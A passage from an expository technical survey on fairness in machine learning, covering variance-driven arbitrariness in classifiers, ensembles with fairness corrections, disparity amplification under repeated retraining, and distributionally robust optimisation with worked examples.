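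The super ensemble narrows these differences. On Old Adult, the distance between men's and women's distributions of self-consistency falls from 0.127 to 0.026, and abstention rates differ by only 3.4 percentage points. Its accuracy gains can still be unequal. On the New York data, it reduces the share of non-Hispanic applicants wrongly predicted to be rejected from 8.6% to 5.8%, but the share of Hispanic or Latino applicants only from 9.0% to 8.0%.

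### Whether the benchmarks are already close to fair

Cooper and colleagues conclude from these experiments that most benchmarks in fair classification are close to fair once one accounts for variance, even before applying a fairness method. In their view, earlier studies that trained only a handful of models often mistook noise for unfairness, and many fairness methods were trying to correct unfairness that did not exist.

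Their evidence includes 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS. In one of them, 20.1% of non-white defendants and 10.1% of white defendants were false positives. In another, the figures were 17.4% and 21.2%, so the gap was reversed. The averages over all the forests were 18.0% and 16.0%. They also trained 100,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS and found that the 100 with the lowest error were, on average, closer to parity than the rest.

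Averaging removes an error gap between groups only to the extent that the gap changes from one training sample to the next. If every sample produces a classifier that errs more on the same group, averaging the classifiers will leave that gap in place, however many there are. Bagging mainly reduces variance, so it does little about gaps that come from noise or bias.

A bigger problem is how the paper reports errors. It defines the false positive rate in the usual way, but its tables give false positives as a share of everyone in the group, whatever their outcome. In each row, the false positive and false negative figures add up to the total error, which the usual rates would not do.

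The difference matters when outcome rates differ between groups. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the published false positive figures are 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 points. The same table implies that about 51% of non-white defendants had no new arrest, compared with 61% of white defendants. Dividing by those shares gives conventional false positive rates of 29% and 21%, a gap of 8 points. The published gap is smaller because a larger share of white defendants had no new arrest and so could be false positives, which partly offsets their lower rate.

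The next table applies this conversion to the main results. Each cell gives the gap between groups in percentage points for single models, the simple ensemble and the super ensemble, in that order. The conventional figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

| Data, model and type of error | Gap as published | Gap in conventional rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, forests, false negatives | 6.3, 4.1, 5.8 | 10, 17, 10 |
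| COMPAS, logistic regression, false positives | 2.1, 3.0, 1.8 | 8, 9, 7 |
| COMPAS, forests, false negatives | 0.9, 3.7, 2.4 | 12, 27, 17 |
| New York mortgages, forests, false negatives | 0.4, 1.1, 2.2 | 2, 1, 4 |

For single forests on the New York data, the main text of the paper gives 0.7, but that is the gap in false positives. The appendix gives the correct figure, 0.4. With either figure, both ensembles widened the published gap.

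Converting to the conventional measure reverses the direction of the gap on Old Adult. By the published measure, men have more false negatives than women, and the simple ensemble reduces the difference. By the conventional measure, single forests miss 46% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. The simple ensemble still misses 46% of the high-earning women it decides on, but only 29% of the men, so the gap grows from 10 points to 17. A developer who read only the published figures would think the ensemble had made the classifier fairer.

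The claim holds for only some of the benchmarks. For logistic regression on Texas mortgages by race and on Californian employment by race, and for forests on Taiwanese credit by sex, the conventional gaps are at most about 2 points even for single models. But on the Californian employment data, logistic regression has a false positive rate of about 35% for women and 24% for men, and on Texas mortgages the gap between ethnic groups is about 11 points. Neither ensemble changes either result noticeably. The models trained on these large datasets agree with each other almost completely, so variance cannot explain the gaps. Cooper and colleagues list Old Adult and Californian employment by sex among the few exceptions to their claim.

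Long and colleagues provide further evidence against a general claim. In their Brazilian exam results, the conventionally measured gap of 0.28 was roughly the same for ordinary forests with different seeds. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of 50,000 records.

The claim also covers only error rates, not how often each group gets a favourable decision. With forests on COMPAS, the gap between the shares of non-white and white defendants whom the model predicts will be arrested again rises from 13.0 points for single forests to 24.3 for the simple ensemble. If a prediction of no arrest is the favourable decision, the statistical rate falls from 0.80 to 0.69. On Old Adult it falls from 0.33 to 0.22. With the super ensemble, the rate is 0.74 on COMPAS and 0.29 on Old Adult. Abstention may therefore move an organisation that has to meet the 80 percent rule further from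 meeting it.

Cooper and colleagues report that the groups in German Credit are statistically equal, but their cleaned version has only 690 records. Even with more than a million forests trained over 1,000 splits, the error for women had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between splits. They say the dataset is too small to support reliable conclusions, so it is weak evidence of either fairness or unfairness.

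Cooper and colleagues accept that reliable violations of fairness metrics matter, but argue that the usual way of measuring them can produce false alarms and hide how arbitrary the decisions are. This argument holds despite the problem with the error rates, because the individual forests do differ widely and self-consistency does not depend on the outcome labels. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko and colleagues, 2023) appeared some months later and found that fairness can emerge from ensembles of deep neural networks. Cooper and colleagues describe its results as similar to theirs, but say that the two papers' settings do not overlap and that *FAIR-Ensemble* does not study arbitrariness. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) maintains the original position that variance is responsible for much of the unfairness researchers have observed.

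### Averaging models that already have a fairness correction

Long and colleagues use an ensemble to undo the disagreement that a fairness correction can add. They train m models with different random seeds, apply a fairness method to each, average the m scores for each person and accept anyone whose average is at least 0.5. Unlike Cooper and colleagues, they never abstain.

They prove that two such ensembles, built separately, give a person similar scores. With equal weights on the models, the probability that the two averages for person x differ by ν or more satisfies

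$$P\left(\left|h(x)-\tilde h(x)\right|\ge\nu\right)\ \le\ 4e^{-\nu^2m/2}$$

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 lies at least ν/2 from its expected value with probability at most 2e^(−ν²m/2). Two averages with the same expected value can differ by ν or more only if at least one of them is off by at least ν/2, so the probability of such a difference is at most 4e^(−ν²m/2).

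Because the bound shrinks exponentially in m, it can cover many people with relatively few extra models. To be 95% sure that two ensembles score one person within 0.1 of each other, the theorem requires 877 models, and for 10,000 people at once it requires about 2,700. The bound gives no guarantee for small ensembles. With 30 models and ν = 0.1, its right-hand side is 3.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

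In practice, much smaller ensembles helped, because the standard deviation of an average of m models falls as 1/√m. If each model gives a student a score of either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 0.5 for one model and 0.09 for the average of 30. Long and colleagues built ten ensembles of each size from models corrected by exponentiated gradient. With 30 models per ensemble on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American school data, the spread in scores for the most affected students fell to the level of ordinary forests.

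Similar scores do not guarantee the same decision. If two ensembles give a student 0.47 and 0.53, one rejects her and the other accepts her. Long and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which assumes that the ensemble is confident, meaning that at most a share θ of people have an average score within δ of 0.5. The probability that two ensembles make identical decisions for n₀ people is then at least

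$$1-n_0\left(4e^{-2\delta^2m}+2\theta\right)$$

Adding models shrinks the exponential term but not the term with θ. For 1,000 people, the theorem guarantees nothing unless fewer than one person in 2,000 is near the threshold. Long and colleagues support the assumption that few people are near it by observing that fairness-corrected models mostly give scores near 0 or 1. This holds for each model separately, but if half of the models give a student 0 and half give her 1, her average is 0.5, where the theorem assumes there is almost nobody. About 20% of the students in their leading example were close to this situation, and detecting a small majority either way would take a very large ensemble. Averaging, like bagging, stabilises decisions for people on whom the models split 70 to 30, but an even split still calls for abstention or some other rule.

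The ensemble also reduces only the variation caused by random seeds. All m models learn from the same records, so a larger m brings the average closer to the score that this dataset would produce, and a new dataset would produce a different score. Training each model on a bootstrap sample, as Cooper and colleagues do, accounts for some of the variation between datasets.

### When an average stays fair

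Long and colleagues found that the gaps between groups stayed low after averaging, but they point out that they have no proof that this always holds, because group fairness constraints are generally not convex. To see how majority voting can create a gap, suppose each of two groups contains three people, and three models each accept one person in each group. In group A the models all choose different people, and in group B they all choose the same one. Every model accepts a third of each group, which is perfect parity, but the majority vote accepts nobody in group A and a third of group B.

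The damage depends on how much the models disagree within each group. Let d₀ be the share of group 0 for whom a typical model's decision differs from the vote, averaged over the models, and let d₁ be the same for group 1. Taking the vote can change a group's acceptance rate by at most that share. If every model keeps the gap in acceptance rates within ε, the gap after voting is therefore at most

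$$\varepsilon+d_0+d_1$$

In the example, ε is 0, d is a third for group A and 0 for group B, and the gap reaches the limit. The same reasoning applies to true and false positive rates if d counts only people with the relevant outcome. An ensemble is therefore safest when its members already agree, and riskiest when one group gets far more inconsistent decisions than the other. Cooper and colleagues found such a difference on Old Adult.

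Some constraints survive averaging. Zafar and colleagues' covariance is linear in the scores, so if every model keeps it below a limit, the averaged score does too. But a low covariance does not ensure equal acceptance rates once the developer applies a threshold. Equal acceptance rates survive if the developer accepts each person at random, with probability equal to the share of models that accept them. In the example, each person in group A would then have a one in three chance of acceptance. The random draw keeps the groups' rates equal, but it brings back the arbitrariness that the ensemble was meant to remove.

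A developer can instead average ordinary models first and then apply a single fairness correction to the averaged scores. The correction targets the deployed classifier, and its thresholds come from steadier scores. Cooper and colleagues suggest combining their ensembles with Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds in this way. They warn that a fairness method may reintroduce some of the variance, and they leave testing the combination to later work. The thresholds would still come from one sample, so those for a group with few records would remain uncertain however many models the developer averaged.

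## How repeated training on average loss widens the gap between groups

Penalties and ensembles make one round of training less dependent on chance, but they assume a fixed population. That assumption fails when a company retrains a speech recogniser on recordings from its own customers, because customers who give up on the product stop supplying recordings. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this situation.

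### The model

The users belong to K groups. Group k makes up a share α_k of the users, and a model with parameters θ has group risk R_k(θ) on its members. The company does not know who belongs to which group, or even how many groups there are. This is realistic for speech recognition or machine translation, where companies rarely ask for demographic details. The goal is to keep the worst group risk low:

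$$R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_k R_k(\theta)$$

In these terms, representation disparity is a low average risk together with a high R_max.

Training happens in rounds. In each round, the company fits θ to its current users by ERM, the users experience the new model, some of them leave and new ones arrive. If u_k is the expected number of users in group k, then

$$u_k^{\text{next}}=u_k\,\nu(R_k(\theta))+b_k$$

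Here the retention function ν gives the share of a group's users who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises. The number of newcomers, b_k, is the same in every round. The simplest choice is ν(x) = 1 − x, with the error rate as the risk. A group of 2,000 users with a 10% error rate and 300 newcomers then grows to 2,100, while the same group with a 30% error rate shrinks to 1,700.

A group's size stops changing when departures equal arrivals, which gives

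$$u_k=\frac{b_k}{1-\nu(R_k)}$$

If ν(x) = 1 − x and the model stays the same, group k settles at size b_k/R_k, where b_k is the number of newcomers it attracts in each round and R_k is its average loss, here its error rate. If two groups attract equally many newcomers but have error rates of 5% and 10%, the first therefore settles at twice the size of the second.

The next model is trained on data in which the smaller group supplies a third of the records instead of half, so ERM gives that group's errors less weight and the model probably serves it worse. More of its members then leave, its share falls again, and the cycle repeats. Disparity amplification is the growth of representation disparity through this loop.

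Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, proved that whichever of a service's two groups keeps more of its users in the first round gains share in every later round. The theorem assumes that the service begins nearly empty, with the two groups in the same ratio as their newcomers, and that the loss the company minimises is also what makes people leave.

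The company may not notice the gap widening. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) points out that the average loss can improve at the same time, because the badly served group makes up less and less of the average.

### When an equal state does not last

Suppose that two groups have the same number of users and the same risk, and that retraining reproduces these numbers exactly. This state is a fair fixed point. It is stable if a small disturbance, such as a few extra arrivals in one group, shrinks with each round of retraining. If the disturbance grows instead, the service drifts away from equality even though it started out fair.

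Proposition 1 of Hashimoto and colleagues gives the test. To see where it comes from, follow one extra user in group j:

1. The extra user adds weight to group j in training, so the parameters move in the direction that lowers group j's risk. The size of the move depends on the gradient g_j, which is the rate at which group j's risk changes with the parameters, and on the curvature H of the average risk. A sharply curved average risk holds the parameters in place, and a flat one lets them slide.
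2. The move changes the risk of every group k, in proportion to g_k. Groups whose gradients point the same way as g_j benefit, and groups whose gradients point the opposite way lose.
3. The change in risk alters how many of group k's users stay. The steepness of the retention function, |ν′|, determines by how much.
4. The extra user also stays for the next round with probability ν(R_j).

The effect of one extra user in group j on the next count of group k is therefore

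$$J_{kj}=\nu(R_k)\,\mathbf 1[k=j]+\alpha_k\,|\nu'(R_k)|\;g_k^{\top}H^{-1}g_j$$

The first term applies only when k and j are the same group. The fixed point is unstable if the matrix J has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, because some pattern of small disturbances then grows every round. (The published formula contains a further term for the way shares depend on counts. It cancels because the gradients, weighted by group share, add up to zero at the minimum of the average risk.)

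When all K groups have equal sizes and equal risks, the test simplifies to Corollary 1. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the group gradients, and ρ(·) the largest eigenvalue. The equal state is unstable if

$$\rho\left(GH^{-1}G^{\top}\right)>\frac{K\,(1-\nu)}{|\nu'|}$$

The left side measures how much the groups' interests conflict. It is large when a small shift in the training mix changes the model a lot and the change helps some groups at the expense of others. It would be zero if one model were best for every group.

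The term 1 − ν on the right is the share of users who leave each round. Newcomers replace them in equal numbers from every group, so high turnover pulls the groups' shares back towards equality. Dividing by |ν′| lowers the threshold when users react strongly to a change in quality.

The condition does not depend on the current gap between the groups. An auditor who examined the service while the groups were equal would find identical group sizes and risks, but could not tell from those numbers whether the groups would stay equal over the next twenty rounds.

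### Estimating a mean for two groups

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the condition with a very simple learning problem. Each user has a number, +1 in one group and −1 in the other. The model is a single number θ, and a user with number z has loss (θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the users' numbers. Retention at loss x is ν(x) = exp(−x). Let 1,000 newcomers join each group in every round.

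When the groups are the same size, the mean is 0 and every user's loss is 1. About 37% (1/e) of each group stays each round, so each group settles at 1,000/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1,582 users.

For Corollary 1, the group risks (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² have gradients −2 and +2 at θ = 0, and the average loss has curvature H = 2. (The paper prints 1/2, which is the inverse.) The matrix on the left is then

$$GH^{-1}G^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

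Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. With K = 2, and with ν and |ν′| both equal to 1/e at a loss of 1, the threshold on the right is 2(1 − 1/e)/(1/e) = 2(e − 1) ≈ 3.4. Since 4 exceeds 3.4, the equal state is unstable.

We can calculate the speed directly. Suppose the +1 group has a small surplus of δ users and the −1 group has a deficit of δ, and let u = 1,582.

1. The mean of all the users' numbers moves from 0 to δ/u.
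2. The +1 group's loss falls from 1 to about 1 − 2δ/u, so its retention rises from 1/e to about (1 + 2δ/u)/e.
3. The next count of the +1 group is (u + δ)(1 + 2δ/u)/e + 1,000. Without the tiny δ² term, this equals u + 3δ/e.

The surplus grows by a factor of 3/e ≈ 1.10 per round. Of the 3 in the numerator, 1 comes from the surplus users themselves and 2 from existing members who stay because the model is slightly better. After 23 rounds the surplus is roughly ten times as large. If both groups gain users equally, the mean does not move and the excess shrinks to 37% of its size each round.

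The first surplus arises by chance. With about 3,164 users in total, the mean of a random sample typically differs from zero by 0.018, which has the same effect on the model as a surplus of 28 users. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, such random fluctuations set off the drift in a classifier that began with high accuracy on both groups.

The table follows the expected counts from a surplus of 100. All the figures come from applying the update rule repeatedly.

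| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,682 | 1,482 | 46.8% | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,911 | 1,368 | 41.7% | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 2,733 | 1,187 | 30.3% | 0.37 | 1.94 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 5,567 | 1,070 | 16.1% | 0.10 | 2.81 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 11,242 | 1,038 | 8.5% | 0.03 | 3.35 | 0.31 |

The minority's share tends to zero mostly because the majority grows. Once θ is close to 1, almost nobody in the majority leaves, so the group grows without limit, by nearly 1,000 users per round. The minority's loss approaches 4, and at that loss only 2% of its members stay from one round to the next. Its count therefore falls only to 1,000/(1 − e⁻⁴) ≈ 1,019, nearly all of them newcomers who have not yet found out how badly the service suits them. A company that tracked the number of minority users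 would see a fall of about a third over the whole process, and might attribute it to market conditions.

The average loss, meanwhile, drops by more than two-thirds in 40 rounds. A company that looked further ahead but still cared only about average loss would set θ to 1 or −1 straight away, because serving one group perfectly gives the lowest average loss among its eventual users.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the minority disappears completely. The majority is at 1 with a population share of 0.7, and the minority is at 0 with a share of 0.3. Each round, the majority's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the groups' losses. That difference is 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share, so the majority's lead over one half grows by 20% per round. Its share goes from 0.70 to 0.74, 0.79,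 0.85 and 0.91, and by the sixth round the majority is the whole population. No newcomers join in this version, so no one replaces the minority members who leave.

The loop does not always get worse when users leave more readily. With ν(x) = exp(−1.3x), the surplus in the first example is multiplied by 0.98 each round, so it slowly dies out. Because more users leave each round, evenly split newcomers make up 73% of the next round's users, up from 63%, and this outweighs the stronger reaction to quality. With ν(x) = exp(−0.5x), more users stay and carry the surplus into the next round, so it grows by a factor of 1.21 per round.

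### Why the median is worse

With the absolute loss |θ − z| instead of the squared loss, the best model is the median. When the groups are exactly equal, every θ between −1 and 1 has the same average loss, so the company can choose 0. One extra user in the +1 group makes θ = 1 the unique best model.

Suppose the groups have 1,583 and 1,581 users. The majority's loss drops from 1 to 0 and all of its members stay, while the minority's loss rises to 2 and only 14% stay. The next round has 2,583 users in the majority and 1,214 in the minority. A difference of two users has cut the minority's share from about half to 32% in one round. With the mean, reaching 32% would take about 19 rounds, starting from a majority surplus of 100 users.

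In Corollary 1's terms, the average loss is flat at the equal state, so H is zero and its inverse is infinite. No retention function can make the equal state stable, because the model jumps regardless of how users react. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a related loss with three groups at the corners of a triangle. Under ERM, outcomes were stable only when one group dominated the other two.

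The mean is less fragile because the squared loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate everywhere. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) showed that this property matters for repeated training of any model whose deployment changes the data, such as a credit score that applicants try to game. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is a straight line in θ, and retraining flips between θ = 1 and θ = −1 for ever, however weakly the model affects the data. On a fixed dataset, by contrast, a lack of strong convexity usually only slows the optimiser, which still reaches a best solution.

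### Adding a penalty

Huang and Vishnoi's penalty makes a loss strongly convex, so it is a natural remedy to try for the widening gap between groups. Here the changed records are the surplus users, and a model that changes less in response to them gives their group a smaller advantage.

Add cθ² to the average loss in the mean example. If the +1 group has share α, the best model is now

$$\theta=\frac{2\alpha-1}{1+c}$$

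The penalty shrinks the mean by a factor of 1 + c. The same calculation as before gives a growth factor for the surplus of

$$\frac1e\left(1+\frac{2}{1+c}\right)$$

This falls below 1 when 2/(1 + c) < e − 1, so growth stops once c exceeds about 0.16. Corollary 1 gives the same threshold, because the penalty raises the curvature H from 2 to 2 + 2c and lowers the left side from 4 to 4/(1 + c). For the median, a similar calculation gives a threshold of about 0.29, so a large enough penalty stabilises even a loss with no curvature of its own.

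Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives the same threshold by a different argument. The sensitivity ε is how far the distribution of users moves when the parameters move by one unit, β is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is the strength of the loss's convexity. If the company retrains from two different starting models, each round multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any start.

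Their theorem assumes that the data depend only on the latest model. This fits the mean example if the company waits for user numbers to settle before it retrains. Near the equal state, ε is then 2/(e − 1) ≈ 1.16. The proof needs β only for changes in the data, for which β is 2, and γ is 2 + 2c. The factor εβ/γ is therefore 1.16/(1 + c), which falls below 1 once c exceeds about 0.16, the same threshold as before.

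A small surplus dies out above this threshold, but a large one may not. With c = 0.18, a service that starts with 3,000 users in one group and 1,000 in the other drifts to about 14,500 and 1,050 and stays there. The equal state is also stable, so which state the service reaches depends on the starting numbers. Solving for the fixed points of the update rule shows that the unequal ones disappear only when c exceeds about 0.21. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a slightly larger c, about 0.24, because it uses the largest ε for any model, 1.24.

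### When the penalty takes sides

The penalty works in this example partly because it pulls θ towards 0, which happens to be halfway between the groups. Suppose both groups were shifted up by 1, to 0 and 2. The fair model would then be θ = 1, and without a penalty all the losses would be the same as before. But the penalty cθ² would still pull θ towards 0, which is now the position of one of the groups.

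With equal groups and a penalty of c = 0.2, the best model is 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 instead of 1. The group at 0 has a loss of 0.69 and the group at 2 has a loss of 1.36, so equal group sizes are no longer a fixed point. The group at 0 keeps more of its users, so its share grows and the model moves further towards it. Once c exceeds about 0.08, this group takes over whatever the starting sizes, and a stronger penalty only makes this happen faster. Retraining eventually stops changing the model, which by then sits at the mean of one group.

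Hashimoto and colleagues write that strong convexity is the best ERM can offer, and that it stabilises the system at "a possibly unfair fixed point". A penalty of c(θ − 1)² would favour neither group, but a company that does not know its groups would not know that 1 is the midpoint. In a classifier with many weights, the usual penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which favours the group that does best under small weights.

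*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated recommendation service with a majority and a niche group, using a comparable penalty on the squared size of the weights. The service drives out the niche group when the majority's share of users exceeds a threshold. In the simulations, a larger penalty lowered that threshold, so the niche group was lost at milder levels of imbalance.

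Stability under repeated training is therefore different from the stability of a learning algorithm. A developer can satisfy Huang and Vishnoi's guarantee in every round while the training set shifts a little further towards one group each time, and the classifier shifts with it.

### The assumptions behind the loop

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no dataset collected by deploying a series of models and recording how the population changed after each one. Models of the feedback loop therefore rest largely on assumptions, some of which strongly affect its predicted speed or direction.

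In the model, retention depends on a group's average risk, so departing users are random members of the group, and its size changes while its makeup stays the same on average. In practice, a speaker whom the recogniser constantly misunderstands probably leaves before a speaker from the same group whom it usually understands. The remaining members would then be easier to serve, and the group's measured risk might fall even though the service had not improved for the people it was failing.

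Newcomers arrive at a constant rate b_k, whatever the quality of the service. This keeps the minority above 1,000 users in the mean example. If dissatisfied users warned their friends, b_k would fall along with retention, and the outcome would be closer to Jin and colleagues' example, where the minority vanishes.

The model assumes that users leave only because of their loss. The mean example is quite sensitive to this assumption, because 4 is not far above 3.4. If a tenth of users also leave every round for unrelated reasons, such as moving abroad, then ν(x) = 0.9 exp(−x), the growth factor falls from 1.10 to 0.99, and a small surplus slowly shrinks. People may also stay for unrelated reasons. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who choose a fixed favourite service some of the time and the most accurate one otherwise.

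In the mean example, users who leave have nowhere else to go. If there were a competitor, the −1 group could move there, the competitor would learn to predict −1, and both groups would end with zero loss. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, found that several services retraining on their own users reach better outcomes than a single service does. This helps little when a market has only one provider or when every provider neglects the same group.

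The assumption that a company can most easily change is that it trains only on its current users. Suppose that half of each training set came from a fixed archive with equal numbers from both groups, perhaps records from the service's early days. The archive's mean is 0, so the model would move only half as far from 0 as the mean of the current users does. This has the same effect as a penalty with c = 1, and the surplus would be multiplied by 2/e ≈ 0.74 each round. Unlike the ordinary penalty, the archive pulls the model towards the midpoint between the groups, wherever that is. It works only if the archive is balanced, which a company without group labels cannot check, and only while the old records still resemble the people who use the service.

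## Training for the worst-served group without group labels

A balanced archive would stop the drift towards one group, but only a company that knows its groups can build one. Hashimoto and colleagues propose training with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which needs just one number, α, a lower limit on the share of the smallest group. The company trains its model to minimise the worst average loss over all populations close to its current users, and defines "close" so that each group on its own is one of those populations.

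### Groups as nearby populations

Let P be the distribution of current users, and let Q be the same people in a different mix. Every person then has a weight w, which is 2 if people like her are twice as common in Q as in P. The chi-squared divergence of Q from P is the average of (w − 1)² over P, and a chi-squared ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence is at most r. DRO looks for the parameters θ with the lowest worst-case risk:

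$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta)=\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)]$$

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the users. A population made up only of this group gives weight 10 to its members and 0 to everyone else, so its divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. For a group with share α, the same sum gives 1/α − 1. A ball of that radius contains every group with a share of at least α, so the worst-case risk is at least as high as the risk of each of those groups. This is Proposition 2 of Hashimoto and colleagues, except that they use a much larger radius, (1/α − 1)², or 81 in the example. Their proof applies the value 81 to all users, but that value is correct only for the tenth who belong to the group.

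Nobody can check every Q in the ball one by one. Proposition 3, a result of John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong, replaces that search with a search over a single number η:

$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\left\{C\left(\mathbb E\left[(\ell(\theta)-\eta)_+^2\right]\right)^{1/2}+\eta\right\},\qquad C=\sqrt{1+r}$$

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a threshold on the loss. People whose loss is below η have no influence on training, and above η a person's influence is proportional to how far their loss exceeds η. With η = 0.5, someone with a loss of 2 has three times as much influence as someone with a loss of 1, and someone with a loss of 0.4 has none.

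To train the model, the developer fixes η, finds the θ that minimises the average of (ℓ − η)₊², and computes the expression in braces. Each η gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the developer looks for the η with the lowest bound. If the loss is convex, this bound is a convex function of η, so a binary search can find its minimum. For a neural network, the developer can treat η as a hyperparameter and use the ordinary training program with the modified loss.

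### The bound on each group's risk

The bound also has a direct proof that does not mention the ball. Write E_k for the average over group k, whose share is at least α. Then for any η,

$$\begin{aligned}R_k-\eta&\le \mathbb E_k\left[(\ell-\eta)_+\right]\\&\le\left(\mathbb E_k\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]\right)^{1/2}\\&\le\left(\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]\right)^{1/2}\end{aligned}$$

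The first line holds because replacing negative values with 0 never lowers an average, and the second because an average never exceeds the root of the average square. The third holds because group k has weight at least α in the overall average and the other users' terms are never negative. Moving η to the right-hand side gives the dual objective with C = α^(−½).

At α = 0.1 this constant is √10 ≈ 3.2. Hashimoto and colleagues give C = (2(1/α − 1)² + 1)^½, which is √163 ≈ 12.8. Their constant is larger partly because their radius is larger. The factor of 2 appears to come from a different definition of the divergence, with a half in front of the average. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the constant for the same radius without the 2, which is √82 ≈ 9.1.

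All three constants give valid bounds, but the larger ones protect much smaller groups than the developer asked for. By the formula C = α^(−½), a constant of 12.8 corresponds to a group with 0.6% of the users. A developer using it to protect a 10% group would train mostly on the few people with the highest losses.

### From one round to all rounds

The bound covers one round of training and assumes that every group still has a share of at least α. If a group shrinks below α, the next model has no guarantee for it. Proposition 4 gives a condition under which this never happens. Suppose that no group ever keeps more than a share ν_max of its users, and that group k supplies a share s_k of the newcomers, with s_k above α. If the total number of users is also no larger than those newcomers and ν_max could sustain, group k stays above α in the next round whenever

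$$\nu(R_k)\ \ge\ 1-(1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{s_k}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1 and ν_max = 0.9, a group that supplies 30% of the newcomers must keep at least 70% of its members each round. A group that supplies 15% must keep at least 85%, because it has fewer newcomers to replace those who leave. If the DRO risk is low enough in each round for every group to meet its condition, all the shares stay above α, so the bound continues to apply in later rounds.

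Hashimoto and colleagues say that the condition is hard to verify. A company without group labels does not know each group's share of the newcomers or how the group's members react to a given loss. The condition may also be impossible to meet, because no model has a low risk for a group whose outcomes are very noisy. But unlike the instability test for ERM, Proposition 4 does not assume that a fair fixed point exists.

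The mean example, with groups at +1 and −1, shows how DRO can stop the loop. Everyone in a group has the same loss, so DRO minimises the larger of the two group losses and chooses θ = 0, whatever the group sizes. Both groups then keep 37% of their users each round, so a surplus of 100 users in one group falls below 1 within five rounds. Under ERM, the surplus grew by about 10% per round. If the groups are at 0 and 2, DRO chooses the midpoint, 1, whereas the ordinary penalty pulled the model towards the group at 0.

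In this example DRO also works for groups somewhat smaller than α. With α = 0.2, the radius is 1/α − 1 = 4. As long as the minority's share is above about 5%, the ball contains an equal mix of the two groups, so the best model is θ = 0.

### The simulations

Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated two groups of points in the plane and a classifier that divides the plane with a straight line. One line classifies both groups well, but the best line for either group alone is right only half the time on the other. In each round, each group loses a share of its members equal to its error rate and gains 1,000 newcomers. The researchers trained logistic regressions for hundreds of rounds and repeated the simulation ten times. With ERM, the minority lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds on most runs, while with DRO accuracy stayed at 0.8. In a separate test of group imbalance, the DRO classifier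 was right on 75% of the minority even when the minority made up 1% of the data.

In the second simulation, three groups are at the corners of a triangle, and the model estimates the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the users. Under DRO, but not under ERM, equal group sizes were the only stable outcome, because the DRO model stays near the centre of the triangle, where all three groups have the same loss and keep the same share of their users.

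In both simulations, a single model can serve every group reasonably well, and DRO can find such a model and keep it. DRO would help much less if the groups' needs conflicted too much for one model to suit them all.

### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with 1,000 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a system that suggested the next word as a person typed. The system learned from 366,361 tweets that earlier research had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. The researchers trained five models with ERM and five with DRO, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets.

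Each worker used a mouse and an on-screen keyboard to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, using the suggestions if they wished. Fifty workers tested each combination of model and dialect. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. For African-American English, median satisfaction was 3.7 with ERM and 4.0 with DRO, and retention (the share who would keep using the system) was 70% with ERM and 85% with DRO. For Standard American English, both measures were slightly lower with DRO. If the number of newcomers is constant, a group that keeps 85% of its users settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%.

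These results are limited evidence about how real users would behave. Workers copied assigned tweets, so a worker in the African-American English condition did not necessarily write that way. Retention was what workers said they intended to do after a single paid task. The researchers did not retrain a model on the workers' typing. They fitted curves to the survey answers for the five training mixes and used those curves to simulate how user numbers would change. The samples were also small. With 50 workers in each condition, a difference of 15 points in retention is less than two standard errors. Fitting a curve across all five mixes uses more of the data and should make the estimate somewhat more reliable.

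The workers' comments suggest that they cared more about correct completion of slang than of common words. Hashimoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the training loss did not quite match what people wanted.

### When a coin flip is the safest prediction

DRO is least informative when the loss only counts mistakes, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed. Suppose a classifier errs on a share e of people. The worst Q in the ball gives extra weight to everyone the classifier gets wrong, and the error rate under that Q is

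$$e+\sqrt{r\,e\,(1-e)}$$

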